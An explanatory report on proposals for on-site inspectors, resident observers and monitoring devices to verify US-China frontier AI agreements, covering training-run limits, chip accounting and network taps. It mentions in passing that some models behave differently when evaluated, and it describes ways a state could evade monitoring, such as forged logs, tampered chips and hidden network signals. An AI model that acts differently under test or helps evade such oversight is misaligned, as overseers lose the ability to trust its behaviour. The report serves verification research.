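# On-site inspectors and resident observers at frontier AI facilities

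## What an inspector at an AI facility would be, and what there is to inspect

In an on-site inspection, one party to an agreement lets people sent by another party, or by an international body, examine its facilities in person to check that it is keeping the agreement. Governments have used these inspections for decades to police limits on nuclear missiles, nuclear material and toxic chemicals. Researchers now ask whether they could work for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, which a small number of companies build in very large data centers. No treaty limits frontier AI yet, but commonly proposed rules include a ceiling on the size of a training run, a duty to test a model before release, and a limit on letting AI systems design their successors.

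As of late November 2026, international AI inspectorates exist only as proposals. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) says that practical arrangements still require further research and testing. The nearest thing in US-Chinese diplomacy is a channel through which each side would notify the other of serious AI incidents. It had not started operating by mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

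### Why a state would want to look

A government that cannot see how advanced its rival's AI is has to guess, and its defense planners will tend to guess high. It can then race, cutting the time its own companies spend on safety, or try to set the rival back. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) describes how a government might corrupt the data used in a rival's training run, or attack the chips much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Choussat and Khoja worry that fear of the other side's military dominance could start a cycle of sabotage and retaliation that ends in a wider conflict. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of independent scientists, likewise treats an AI arms race as a real risk in its brief *Verification of Frontier AI*, and sees trusted ways of checking claims as a means of lowering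 it.

Inspection is meant to reduce guesswork about what a rival is doing. If American inspectors could confirm that China had no secret training run under way, and Chinese inspectors could confirm the same about the United States, each government would have one less reason to hurry. Each might also be more willing to sign an agreement. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) expect states to accept rules much more readily when they can check compliance. They say a useful check must give reliable warning before a cheating party gains a meaningful advantage. The prospect of such a warning may deter cheating.

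Reassurance from inspections removes only the part of the motive to race that comes from not knowing what a rival is doing. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A government that wants the lead for its own sake will still want it after inspections. An honest inspector may also report that the rival is ahead, which is a reason to speed up. Inspections also face what the UN board calls the transparency-security tradeoff, because even the location and number of chips can reveal strategic secrets, and a list of sites shared for reassurance could be used to choose targets.

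### Who the inspector is, and who sends them

In this report, an inspector is a person sent by another state or an outside body, with agreed rights of access, to check compliance at a facility. Inspectors ordinarily visit a site and then leave. New START, the US-Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side up to 18 visits a year to count things such as the warheads on deployed missiles. Some treaties also allow short-notice visits when one party suspects another of cheating. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can carry out these "challenge inspections" at chemical sites.

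A resident observer stays at one facility continuously. START I, New START's predecessor, provided for this at certain sites. A host who knows the date of the next inspection can swap equipment the week before, but this is much harder with a foreign observer on the premises every day. The drawback is that the host has to accept that constant foreign presence.

An embedded evaluator differs from an inspector, though the work can look similar. The evaluator is an outside safety assessor who works inside an AI company, by agreement with that company, and has access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes one example, in which the company began giving such access in October 2026 to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators post inside the largest banks, according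 to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The comparison is loose because a bank examiner works for a public authority with legal powers, whereas METR is there because the company agreed to have it. An inspector would also report to a foreign government on whether the United States is keeping a treaty, which METR does not do.

An inspector could work for one of three employers. The first is the rival state, which could send its own officials, as Washington and Moscow did under the nuclear treaties. Choussat and Khoja propose this for the United States and China and call it whole-lab inspection. These inspectors would have a strong incentive to look hard, but they would also work for the government that would benefit most from anything they learned beyond what the inspection required.

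A new treaty body could hire them instead. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of training and restrict dangerous kinds of research. Verification would be central because the members would not trust one another. Such a coalition could run its own inspectorate, with staff employed jointly by all the members, but it would have to build the inspectorate from scratch and agree on whom to hire.

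The last candidate is an existing agency, most obviously the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Wasil and colleagues make more modest use of the IAEA and the OPCW, as sources of lessons for a new institution. Their reason for caution about the analogy seems sound: inspecting AI requires expertise in software and computation, which a person trained to measure uranium does not have.

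### What training is, and what it leaves behind

What an inspector could look for depends on how companies make frontier AI models. Such a model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Before training, the weights are random and the output is gibberish. Training is the computation that adjusts the weights little by little until the output is useful.

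The first and traditionally the largest stage is pre-training. The developer feeds the model huge amounts of text and other data, the model predicts what comes next, and after each batch of predictions the training software adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors. Thousands of chips do this together for weeks or months. In post-training, developers refine the model using worked examples, human judgments about which of two answers is better, and tasks such as programming problems whose solutions a computer can score automatically. Much of a model's skill at particular jobs comes from this stage. Once training is over, people use the model, and the computation that produces each answer is called inference.

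The size of a training run is commonly measured in total FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one arithmetic step on a chip, such as an addition or a multiplication. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Wasil and colleagues put the most powerful models of 2024 at roughly 10²⁵ FLOP. If each chip sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second, that much work would take one chip more than 300 years, a thousand chips about 116 days, and 100,000 chips about 28 hours. The largest runs have grown since 2024. The UN board reports that the computation behind frontier training has doubled roughly every six months over the past decade, and two more years at that pace would multiply it by sixteen.

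Training produces a file of weights, and anyone who copies that file has the model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. An arms inspector can count missiles because each one is a single large object that takes a truck to move. A trained model is small and easy to copy and move, so most proposals for inspection start from the chips.

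The UN board gives the case for starting with chips. Frontier training requires large numbers of advanced chips, which sit in big buildings and draw a lot of power. Officials can count these chips and withhold them. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced ones. Data and algorithms have none of these properties, since anyone can copy them.

### The data center and the developer

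Inspectors could work in two places. One is the data center, the building that houses the chips. There they could record the chips' identifying numbers, compare them with the inventory the host declared, and open a sample of machines to look for tampering. They could trace the network cables to see how many chips can work together as one machine, since training on thousands of chips requires them to exchange results constantly over very fast links. They could meter the electricity, which would let an engineer estimate how much computation the site is doing, though Wasil and colleagues caution that such coarse measurements may catch only large violations. They could also watch the gates to track chips arriving and leaving, but they would learn almost nothing about models this way, because models are transferred over the network.

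The other place is the developer, meaning the offices and internal systems of the company that designs the model. An inspector there would find the code that defines a training run, the logs of experiments, the records of tests and the people who did the work. AI companies already keep much of this material for their own purposes. Interviews may matter as much as documents. A government determined to cheat can stop its employees from contacting an outside authority, and Wasil and colleagues suggest regular face-to-face interviews as one way around this. The weights involve both places, since they are stored in a data center while the developer's systems control who may read or copy them.

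Many developers rent their computing, so the data center often belongs to a different company and is sometimes in a different country. The UN board points out that a developer can escape checks tied to location by renting capacity in another jurisdiction. An inspector who sees only the data center knows that the chips are busy but may not know what they are running. An inspector who sees only the developer can read a description of a training run without knowing whether it matches what the chips did, or whether other chips elsewhere did additional work.

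### Four claims, from easy to hard

An inspector can't check a goal like "develop AI safely" until someone turns it into statements that evidence could confirm or refute. Shih and colleagues devote part of their paper to this step. Four such statements cover most of what inspectors would check under the proposals.

The simplest claim to check is that certain chips are where the host says they are. The host submits a list, and the inspectors pick racks and compare serial numbers. Treaty inspectors have long experience with this kind of counting. But a correct list may still be incomplete, and counting at declared sites won't reveal a hall that the host left off. To find one, a state needs other methods, such as satellite images, customs records and chip manufacturers' sales figures.

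A claim that no training run has exceeded a threshold is harder to verify, because it concerns what the chips did over time. Sometimes counting the chips is enough. A site with a thousand of the chips in the example above cannot reach 10²⁵ FLOP in a month, but a site with 100,000 can do it in a little over a day, and the building will look the same afterward. An inspector at a large site therefore needs a record of the chips' activity, and Wasil and colleagues think that data center inspections probably could not detect a forbidden run unless the chips kept such logs. A developer could try to evade detection by falsifying the logs or splitting the work among several smaller sites. Post-training adds another difficulty, since several modest runs, each below the threshold, may together make a model markedly more capable.

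Suppose next that the agreement requires a company to test each model before using it, for instance to find out whether it can help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks. An inspector can read the test records and question the staff. The inspector must also confirm that the model in use is the one the company tested, by comparing the two sets of weights or at least a digital fingerprint of each. The UN board includes compliance with evaluation procedures among the things that outsiders can verify now or soon. It does not include the inner workings of a model, because current techniques are too weak to demonstrate these reliably to another party. An inspector could thus confirm that the tests took place without knowing whether the model is safe. Even judging whether the tests were any good takes a specialist, because some models behave differently when they are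 being evaluated.

The hardest claim to verify is that AI systems are not doing AI research unsupervised. It matters because of the fear that models will design better models, which will design better ones still, faster than people can follow. IFP, a US think tank, wants the US government to use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures for the risks of automated AI research. But inspectors have no object to count and no single threshold to check. An AI system that writes code for a new training method runs on the same chips, and does the same kind of inference, as one that writes code for a bank. Choussat and Khoja suggest that inspectors could look into the jobs that use the most computing power, limit how long AI agents work on their own, track how much inference the company devotes to internal use, and insist that only a person may start a training run.

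Each of these still requires someone to judge what counts as supervision. An engineer who approves four hundred machine-written changes in an afternoon has, on paper, supervised all of them. To decide whether that satisfies the agreement, an inspector would have to read the changes, talk to the engineer and understand the research, which requires working at the developer rather than the data center. A state could avoid such scrutiny without deceiving the inspector by moving the work to an organization that nobody has registered as an AI developer, where the inspector has no right to enter.

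## The case for placing human inspectors inside AI companies now

An inspector can judge some claims, such as a company's claim that people really supervise its AI research, only from inside the company. The most direct proposal is therefore to put inspectors there, starting with existing tools. Its supporters would welcome better monitoring technology, but they don't think governments have to wait for it.

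On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message. Choussat and Khoja argue that tamper-proof, privacy-preserving monitoring would be nice to have, but that a slowdown doesn't depend on it, because two governments that wanted one badly enough could send inspectors. They are answering a common objection from people who share the employees' goal but think a deal with China is years away. These people reason that neither government would accept monitoring that exposed its companies' secrets, and that monitoring that protects secrets can't yet withstand a determined state. A government with the chips in its own buildings could extract the secret key that a chip uses to identify itself, or flip bits in its circuits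 with a laser, and so pass off a forbidden job as a permitted one.

### How whole-lab inspection would work

Choussat and Khoja published their plan for whole-lab inspection in the online magazine AI Frontiers in August 2026, crediting the premise to Dan Hendrycks, an American AI safety researcher. The United States and China would each admit the other's inspectors to its frontier AI companies. The inspectors would have broad physical access, so they could work alongside staff in the offices and data centers, examine the hardware and see what people were working on. They could also read, but not change, the company's internal messages, work logs, code repositories and compute telemetry, which is the running record of the jobs on its chips. Choussat and Khoja compare this to the view of a chief information security officer, the executive who protects a company's systems, but without the power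 to operate those systems.

Much of the method's strength would come from comparing these sources. Suppose the telemetry shows that one job occupied 20,000 chips for nine days. An inspector could look up who submitted it, read the code, find the messages in which the team planned it, and ask the engineers what it was for. To disguise the job, a company would need a false story consistent with all of these sources.

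No team of inspectors could read everything that a company with thousands of employees writes. Choussat and Khoja suggest that AI systems first search the company's data for possible violations, which a person would then examine. The inspectors could use the company's own AI agents or outside systems that they trust. The company's agents would be quicker to set up, but someone might have instructed them to skip certain files.

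### The limits inspectors could check

Choussat and Khoja worry most about an intelligence explosion, a runaway cycle of AI systems designing their successors. They propose checks on large jobs, unsupervised work and internal inference, and would also forbid AI systems to authorize new deployments. Although they write of inspectors enforcing such limits, an inspector with read-only access could report a breach but not stop a job. The host government would then have to act on the report, or the other side would have to respond.

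For post-training, they suggest measuring the model before and after. If its abilities or efficiency rose by more than the agreement allowed, the parties could forbid its release or the training tasks that produced the gain. This would help address a weakness of FLOP limits, since several modest post-training runs can stay under them. Inspectors could also check which skills the training data targets, such as coding, using a computer or diagnosing disease. The agreement could then allow some kinds of work, including narrow scientific work in areas like medicine, and training that makes a model harder to misuse.

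Inspectors could also confirm that a data center can do inference but not pre-training. Choussat and Khoja don't explain how a company would limit a data center this way, but Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe a method in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Large-scale training depends on fast links among thousands of chips, while a few dozen to a few hundred can run a finished model efficiently. A company could therefore wire its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and slow links between groups. The slow links would carry text in and out, but not the traffic that training requires. Inspectors could check the cabling in person and with cameras, without reading the company's code. However, the limits might also prevent the use of image and video models, and researchers keep finding ways to train over slower connections.

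Choussat and Khoja think that joint inspection of this kind could be enough for many years of delay. The two governments could spend that time developing monitoring technology that needs fewer people and exposes less.

### Why its supporters think it would work

Choussat and Khoja's first reason is that companies already keep the necessary records. They say most AI companies record employees' screens and keystrokes to produce training data and help with automation. The companies also save logs of experiments and computing jobs to track their chips and archive their research. Giving inspectors a full view might then require little more than connecting these systems and granting read access. Choussat and Khoja say an unauthorized training run at such a company would be very hard to start unnoticed.

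Foreign inspectors with this much access would learn much that has nothing to do with compliance. Choussat and Khoja accept this but argue that it would change little, because states can already steal the same secrets. Employees move between companies, publish their work and post breakthroughs on internal message boards. Even if companies stopped all that, a foreign government could bribe or coerce insiders, exploit flaws in networking software, or plant spyware in hardware before delivery. If one country raced ahead, its rival would soon obtain its methods. Their argument rests partly on the record of theft from AI companies and partly on a judgment about how well companies could defend themselves if they tried.

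That leaves projects at sites inspectors don't know about. Choussat and Khoja propose that the governments force the leading chip producers to hand over production and sales records, and compare the total with the chips at declared projects. Satellite images and electricity use would provide a further check. A large secret project should show up as a large number of missing chips, even if nobody had found the building. This works only because few companies can make advanced chips and chip factories are hard to hide.

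### Access in place of missing technology

Scher and Thiergart argue that greater access can often make up for immature verification technology, which is a more general reason to think people could do the job now. The table lists some of the technical methods they describe and what people could do instead.

| What the other side wants to know | Technical method, with Scher and Thiergart's estimate of the time needed | What people with access could do |
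|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Chips that prove their own location remotely: 2–4 years | Count a sample against a register and install cameras |
| What the chips are doing | Secure processors, in tamper-proof cases, that monitor each chip: 2–5 years | Read the code that the chips are running |
| Whether the company tested the model it uses | Sealed computing environments that identify the model: 1–4 years | Watch the tests alongside the company's staff |

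Interviews and whistleblower protections also need no new technology, and Scher and Thiergart expect them to be critical if governments need to verify an agreement soon. They are more flexible than sensors, which can confirm narrow facts about a chip, because an engineer can say whether the company is keeping a loosely worded promise about safety.

Placing inspectors inside AI companies exposes sensitive information to them. In some of the futures that Scher and Thiergart consider, the code and weights of a frontier model are among a government's most closely held secrets, comparable to the location of its nuclear weapons. They mention one compromise, inspectors who live on site and have limited communication with their home country. These would be resident observers working under unusually strict rules, and the restrictions would have to continue after they went home.

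Scher and Thiergart are much less optimistic about the field as a whole. They judge that "the vast majority" of the verification approaches they reviewed need years of research and development before anyone could use them. They have low confidence in most of their estimates, which assume that governments everywhere would respond as urgently as the United States did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In the long run they prefer technical methods, because these could reveal less, and they want work on the slowest ones to begin early. Their argument therefore supports sending inspectors now to cover the years before those methods are ready. It doesn't show that inspectors could replace those methods permanently, or that they would catch a state willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating, which is the kind of opponent Scher and Thiergart have in mind.

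### A draft treaty with inspectors in it

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit, has gone furthest in turning on-site inspection into treaty language. Its researchers think superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would probably cause human extinction if companies built it with current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is a full draft treaty to stop companies from doing so, with a commentary on each article.

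The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP of computation. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need advance approval and would be monitored, while smaller runs would be free of both requirements. A separate ceiling of 10²³ FLOP covers further training of existing models. These limits are strict. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used about three times that much for its V3 model. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling low partly because algorithms improve. On past trends, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year, so a fixed ceiling would permit steadily more capable models. For the same reason, they would ban research that makes training general-purpose models much more efficient.

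The limits would be useless if chips could be anywhere, so within 120 days each country would have to bring every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a facility it had declared to the treaty body. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centers could stay where they are, but smaller clusters might have to move. Countries would also register each cluster's location, chip types and serial numbers, and update the register at least every 90 days. Scher and colleagues chose 16 because an undeclared cluster of that size, running at half its maximum speed, would need about a week to reach the lower limit of 10²² FLOP but two years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴.

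Before any run between the two thresholds, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would review the code to check that it used only approved methods. Both would have to consent in writing, and neither could remove data or storage devices. Continuous monitoring of the declared facilities would combine inspectors with cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared work. If this couldn't provide enough assurance about what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. The two countries could also interview AI researchers and place auditors inside high-risk organizations, including former AI companies.

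Scher and colleagues doubt that it would be enough to watch a data center from its perimeter, as American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk. They point out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. A private business can therefore operate with permanent inspectors on site, though these inspectors work for the government of the plant's own country.

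The draft treaty is weak on suspected secret sites. A challenge inspection would need the consent of every member of the Executive Council, which at first would consist only of the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of itself. The accuser could still treat the refusal as evidence, and the draft allows both countries to use their own intelligence services.

Scher and colleagues believe their plan would be "technically sufficient to forestall the development of ASI if implemented today" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). They add that advances in AI could undermine the plan and that the political will for it does not exist. "Today" meant November 2025. Their commentary says monitoring was easier because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much through inference alone. Eight months after the draft appeared,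 the employees' statement was about automated AI research, which is largely a matter of inference. The claim of sufficiency is therefore weaker now than when it was made. The draft is also not fully independent support for the access argument, since Aaron Scher worked on both papers.

### The premises it cannot do without

Inspection depends first on willing governments. Choussat and Khoja say that once the technical objection is answered, only political will is missing, but that is a major obstacle. If one country refused to admit inspectors, Choussat and Khoja would fall back on export controls, sabotage of chip suppliers and cyberattacks on training runs. These might slow the rival, but they would also risk starting the cycle of sabotage and retaliation that inspection is meant to prevent.

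The records must also stay accurate after foreigners begin to read them. A company's logs are reliable today largely because its own engineers depend on them. A government that intended to cheat could move the forbidden work to a separate system and leave the ordinary logs in order. Scher and Thiergart concede that inspectors may find it hard to be sure that the code they see is the code the chips are running. Chip-hour accounting, which compares the declared work with the total work the chips could have done, is one way to test this.

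The argument about secrets holds only if theft is nearly as easy as Choussat and Khoja say, and stays that way. If a company could keep its best methods from foreign spies, admitting inspectors would give a rival something it could not otherwise get. Better security, which many supporters of a slowdown also want, would therefore increase what companies could lose through inspection.

Finally, dangerous AI must continue to require many chips from few suppliers. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data center with 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect detection to become quite difficult below 100. As algorithms improve, smaller sites become more useful to a cheater. China is also building its own chip industry, so a count based on TSMC's and Nvidia's sales records would miss some chips unless Chinese manufacturers disclosed theirs too.

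## The case for instruments first, with inspectors to check them

Choussat and Khoja would let inspectors read almost everything an AI company writes down. Other researchers want devices to do the routine monitoring. The devices would run around the clock and send the inspecting party very little information, ideally only whether the host had passed or failed an agreed test. Inspectors would still go inside to install the equipment, check it for tampering and investigate alarms.

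Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that the world already has millions of AI chips. Inspecting a single AI data center in detail might be a substantial task, and doing this often at every site would be infeasible. An inspector wouldn't know what the chips did after the visit. Instruments can also protect company secrets better than inspectors can. Engineers can build a device that sends out only one agreed result, but a person who has read a company's code will remember some of it.

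### Six layers

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe how devices and people could work together. Their RAND working paper draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews, and has not been formally peer reviewed. They consider only work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months, and they assume a government determined to hide a violation. The host first declares its chips and what it did with them. The inspecting party then checks whether the declared work happened as described, whether it followed the rules, whether the declared chips did anything else, and whether the host has undeclared chips.

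Baker and colleagues describe six "layers," each a set of similar methods that could answer all four questions on its own.

| Layer | How it would reveal a violation | What people do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of the work they have done | Inspect random chips for tampering | These features have a mixed security record, and the inspecting party may not trust the manufacturer |
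| Network taps | Devices copy data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work | Vet the design, oversee manufacture and take a random sample apart | The most thorough taps require redesigned networking hardware |
| Analog sensors | Devices measure power use and other physical signs of how hard the chips are working | Vet the sensors in the same way, and run trusted computers that repeat samples of the declared work | Measurements are imprecise |
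| Whistleblower programs | Employees report violations in confidence | Meet employees regularly in person | A violator may involve only a few loyal people |
| Interviews | Employees' answers contradict one another | Ask questions within an agreed scope | Employees may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Agencies find evidence without the host's help | Recruit sources and intercept communications | Other countries may be unable to check the evidence |

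A government can cheat a single layer of verification by exploiting its weakest point. If taps account for every job at declared sites but nobody can find undeclared sites, a cheating government will build an undeclared one. With several layers, it has to defeat all of them. If three independent layers each had an even chance of catching a violation, the violator would escape all three one time in eight, and six such layers one time in 64. Nobody has measured the real odds, which surely differ from layer to layer.

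The layers are also only "largely" independent, as Baker and colleagues put it. Both taps and sensors need tamper-evident casings and trusted computers to analyze what they collect, so a flaw in the casings could defeat two layers at once. But people can also strengthen the technical layers. To get around a chip's security features, a government might need engineers to find a flaw, alter the hardware or substitute a different design at the factory. Any of them could disclose the effort, and frontier AI already involves many people. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 to Gemini.

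On-site inspection is not one of the six layers. Baker and colleagues list visits to suspected secret sites among 15 supplementary methods, because a determined host could evade these visits, for example by putting a data center underwater or disguising it as another kind of building. Within the layers, inspectors mostly protect the monitoring equipment, a much smaller role than they would have in whole-lab inspection.

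### The Oxford design

Harack and colleagues published their report for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in July 2025, the same month Baker and colleagues published theirs. They deliberately assumed difficult conditions, in which developers could train large models across many small sites, algorithms might improve quickly, and a treaty might have to cover AI used by armies and intelligence agencies. A method that works under these conditions has to reveal almost nothing about the work it checks.

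The proposed solution uses cryptographic commitments, which are short strings of characters that a computer calculates from data. A string doesn't reveal the data, but changing the data would produce a different string. As the host's chips work, the system produces commitments to the code, model and data they use. The host gives these strings to the inspecting party and keeps everything else. Later, the host brings the original material to a mutually trusted data center, which both sides build and secure together. Computers there recalculate the strings to confirm that the material is genuine, run the inspecting party's tests on it and release only the results.

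Harack and colleagues describe two ways to produce the commitments. One uses confidential computing, a feature of some leading AI chips that lets people run an agreed program on private data and see only the result. The other adds narrow-purpose devices to the data center's network, so nobody has to trust the AI chips. A treaty could use both, so that a government that found a flaw in one would still have to get past the other.

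In this design, inspectors check all of a data center's hardware at the start. They return to check small parts of it after repairs, or when the inspecting party demands a challenge inspection, and they make random visits for checks that are possible only on site. Harack and colleagues think that a reasonable number of inspectors could manage this. They also think a walk through a data center would reveal little that is sensitive, since inspectors would see the building's layout, the equipment and how it is connected, which they are there to inspect under the treaty.

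That reassurance doesn't extend to the developer's offices. For questions that need human judgment, Harack and colleagues suggest an "assessor", who could examine code, data and models inside a tightly controlled facility. Baker and colleagues add that the parties could physically isolate an assessor who volunteered for it. They also consider giving the job to an AI system whose memory the parties could wipe afterward, though they don't know when AI will be reliable enough.

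### What engineers have built so far

The 2026 proposals try to avoid waiting for new chips. The most detailed is Naci Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft published partly so that specialists could find its mistakes. It describes equipment that could be added to existing data centers and used by two governments that do not trust each other's electronics at all. According to Cankaya, nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. He therefore wants each side to rely on its own computers and otherwise trust only parts simple enough to inspect, such as glass splitters that copy the light in a fiber-optic cable.

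Network taps would sit on the cables that connect groups of AI servers to the outside. Each tap would turn the passing traffic into cryptographic commitments, and only these would leave the building. A splitter would give the host a copy of everything the tap sent, so the host could check for smuggled secrets. The inspecting party would then choose commitments at random, and the host would feed the matching traffic into a sealed room inside its own data center. At least three computers in the room would re-run the work, one trusted by the host, one by the inspecting party and one by a third party. No result would leave the room unless the computers' outputs matched.

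Random sampling limits how many records inspectors have to check. If 3,000 random checks find no false records, the inspecting party can be 95 percent confident that no more than about one record in 1,000 is false. This holds however many records there are, so a larger data center doesn't need more checks.

Cankaya divides the physical security work by how often it has to happen. Cameras, sensors and possibly guards of mixed backgrounds would continuously monitor the people who enter and what they touch, the cabling, the outer perimeter, and any stray radio or sound signals that could carry data past the taps. Inspectors would occasionally check random samples of the simple optical parts, the seals and the origin of each device. If the guards came from the inspecting side, the host would in effect have resident observers, although they would watch equipment and doors and never read the company's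 messages.

Some of the parts, such as network taps, are ordinary commercial products. Stock exchanges and telephone companies already use taps, and the German exchange operator Deutsche Börse used 60 tapping and recording devices at one installation in Frankfurt. Using taps to catch a cheating government is new. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) describes two early projects. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that combines taps with re-running AI work on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a testbed of H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring. That team controls the test plan and publishes its failures as well as its successes. The paper is the companies' own account of their work and contains no results.

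Other parts remain designs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic plan for a gateway on a data center's outside connection. The gateway would need a filter to stop anyone from hiding messages in the timing or labels of network traffic. Researchers at Rice University built one from a programmable switch, but Cankaya thinks a treaty would probably need a version fixed in hardware, which nobody has made. Nobody has mass-produced suitable shielding for the servers either.

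Re-running work exactly is also difficult. Cankaya has done it with a small model answering questions, but training is harder. In reply to a reader, he suggested starting with inference and examining finished models until checks on training are ready. Another reader pointed out that software judging whether a use was forbidden would raise false alarms, so a cheater could hide among them while the inspecting party learned to ignore the warnings. Cankaya acknowledges this danger in his draft and calls for an agreed procedure for tracing each alarm to an error or to cheating, but he doesn't supply one. People would probably have to do the tracing, and they might need much more access than the routine checks allow. His design also doesn't address undeclared data centers.

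### How long the devices would take

Baker and colleagues say that people-based layers could provide some assurance with little preparation, but that a determined state could probably circumvent the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. They give no date for that progress. Security features in chips seem likely to take the longest, since hardware flaws often can't be fixed after manufacture. Replacing 4 million H100s, about as many data center chips as Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each. Taps and sensors avoid that expense, but precise monitoring might require one for every chip.

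Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and deploy devices outside the chips in as little as several months of focused effort, while new features inside chips would take several years. They estimate that the whole system would take "a few years" of serious work. They rate rules on data center computation as unverifiable now and verifiable after five years of such effort. They also say many questions remain about the cost, difficulty and time needed to install the network devices at scale. Cankaya wants a system that governments could deploy in weeks or months, but this is a design requirement, not a forecast.

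These estimates count from when governments begin a serious effort. Baker and colleagues found only $4.1 million granted in 2024 for one family of devices, and an expected $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for hardware mechanisms generally. In July 2026, AI company employees were still asking the US government to support the work. The few years the Oxford report estimates may therefore have barely begun. The report also gives only limited confirmation of the RAND paper, because Miles Brundage, a researcher on AI verification, worked on both.

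Waiting has drawbacks even if the devices eventually work. Sensors can miss a small share of a data center's activity, and that share becomes more useful as algorithms improve. At the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues cite, the same share could do nine times as much after two years. Baker and colleagues therefore expect off-chip devices to be most useful early in an agreement.

Checks that rely on people may lose value too. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) predicts that by the time an international agreement takes effect, AI systems will probably do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it. Fewer people would then know enough to report a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest that states could require AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. Anyone who removed that behavior would become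 a potential witness. The prospect of fewer human witnesses is a strong reason to develop instruments, and also a reason to use those witnesses while there are still many of them.

### The reply from those who would start with people

Those who want inspectors now can point out that visits require no new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", but notes that it takes a lot of labor and can't provide continuous monitoring. Choussat and Khoja would address the second problem by keeping inspectors inside the company, with access to its logs, until less intrusive technology is ready.

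Supporters of instruments concede part of this. Harack and colleagues say that governments could set up people-based checks comparatively quickly, and that these might be politically useful even alone. They doubt that such checks would be enough to support an agreement by themselves, since the host could keep witnesses away from inspectors or employ only loyal people. The remaining dispute is mainly about how much the first inspectors should see. Supporters of instruments have a good argument for limiting this, because inspectors will still know what they have read after devices replace them.

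A limited start would avoid much of that exposure. Inspectors could register chips, map cables, seal equipment and interview staff on agreed subjects, and most of this groundwork would be needed for the devices later anyway. Governments could also practice without a treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes enforcing US chip export rules with methods that might later serve an international agreement, as a way to test them. It rates live video tours of data centers, directed by a remote auditor, as relatively established, and checking a chip's location from the delay in its replies as still novel.

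Both approaches require letting people from the inspecting side into the data center. Someone has to install taps, open casings and check seals there, so a government that refuses all foreign inspectors also rules out most of the instruments.

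## The case against hosting foreign inspectors

Some people who would refuse foreign inspectors oppose any slowdown in AI. Others would welcome a slowdown but doubt that inspections could support it. Together they make five arguments, and a government could accept one without accepting the others.

### The leader has more to lose

If the United States and China opened their AI companies to each other's inspectors on identical terms, Chinese inspectors would see what the strongest companies planned to do next, while American inspectors would mostly see methods their own side already had. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, as saying that the United States is only six to nine months ahead, so "really, every month counts". Sacks was explaining the need to race, but by his estimate an inspector who brought home six months' worth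 of methods would erase most or all of that lead.

Daley (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Proving the Negative* about a milder agreement, in which each country would only declare its large training runs in advance. Both countries might want these warnings if neither expected a short lead to last. But if a large enough lead could become permanent, the leader would weaken its lead by warning the follower, and "the leader would not be incentivized to participate in monitoring."

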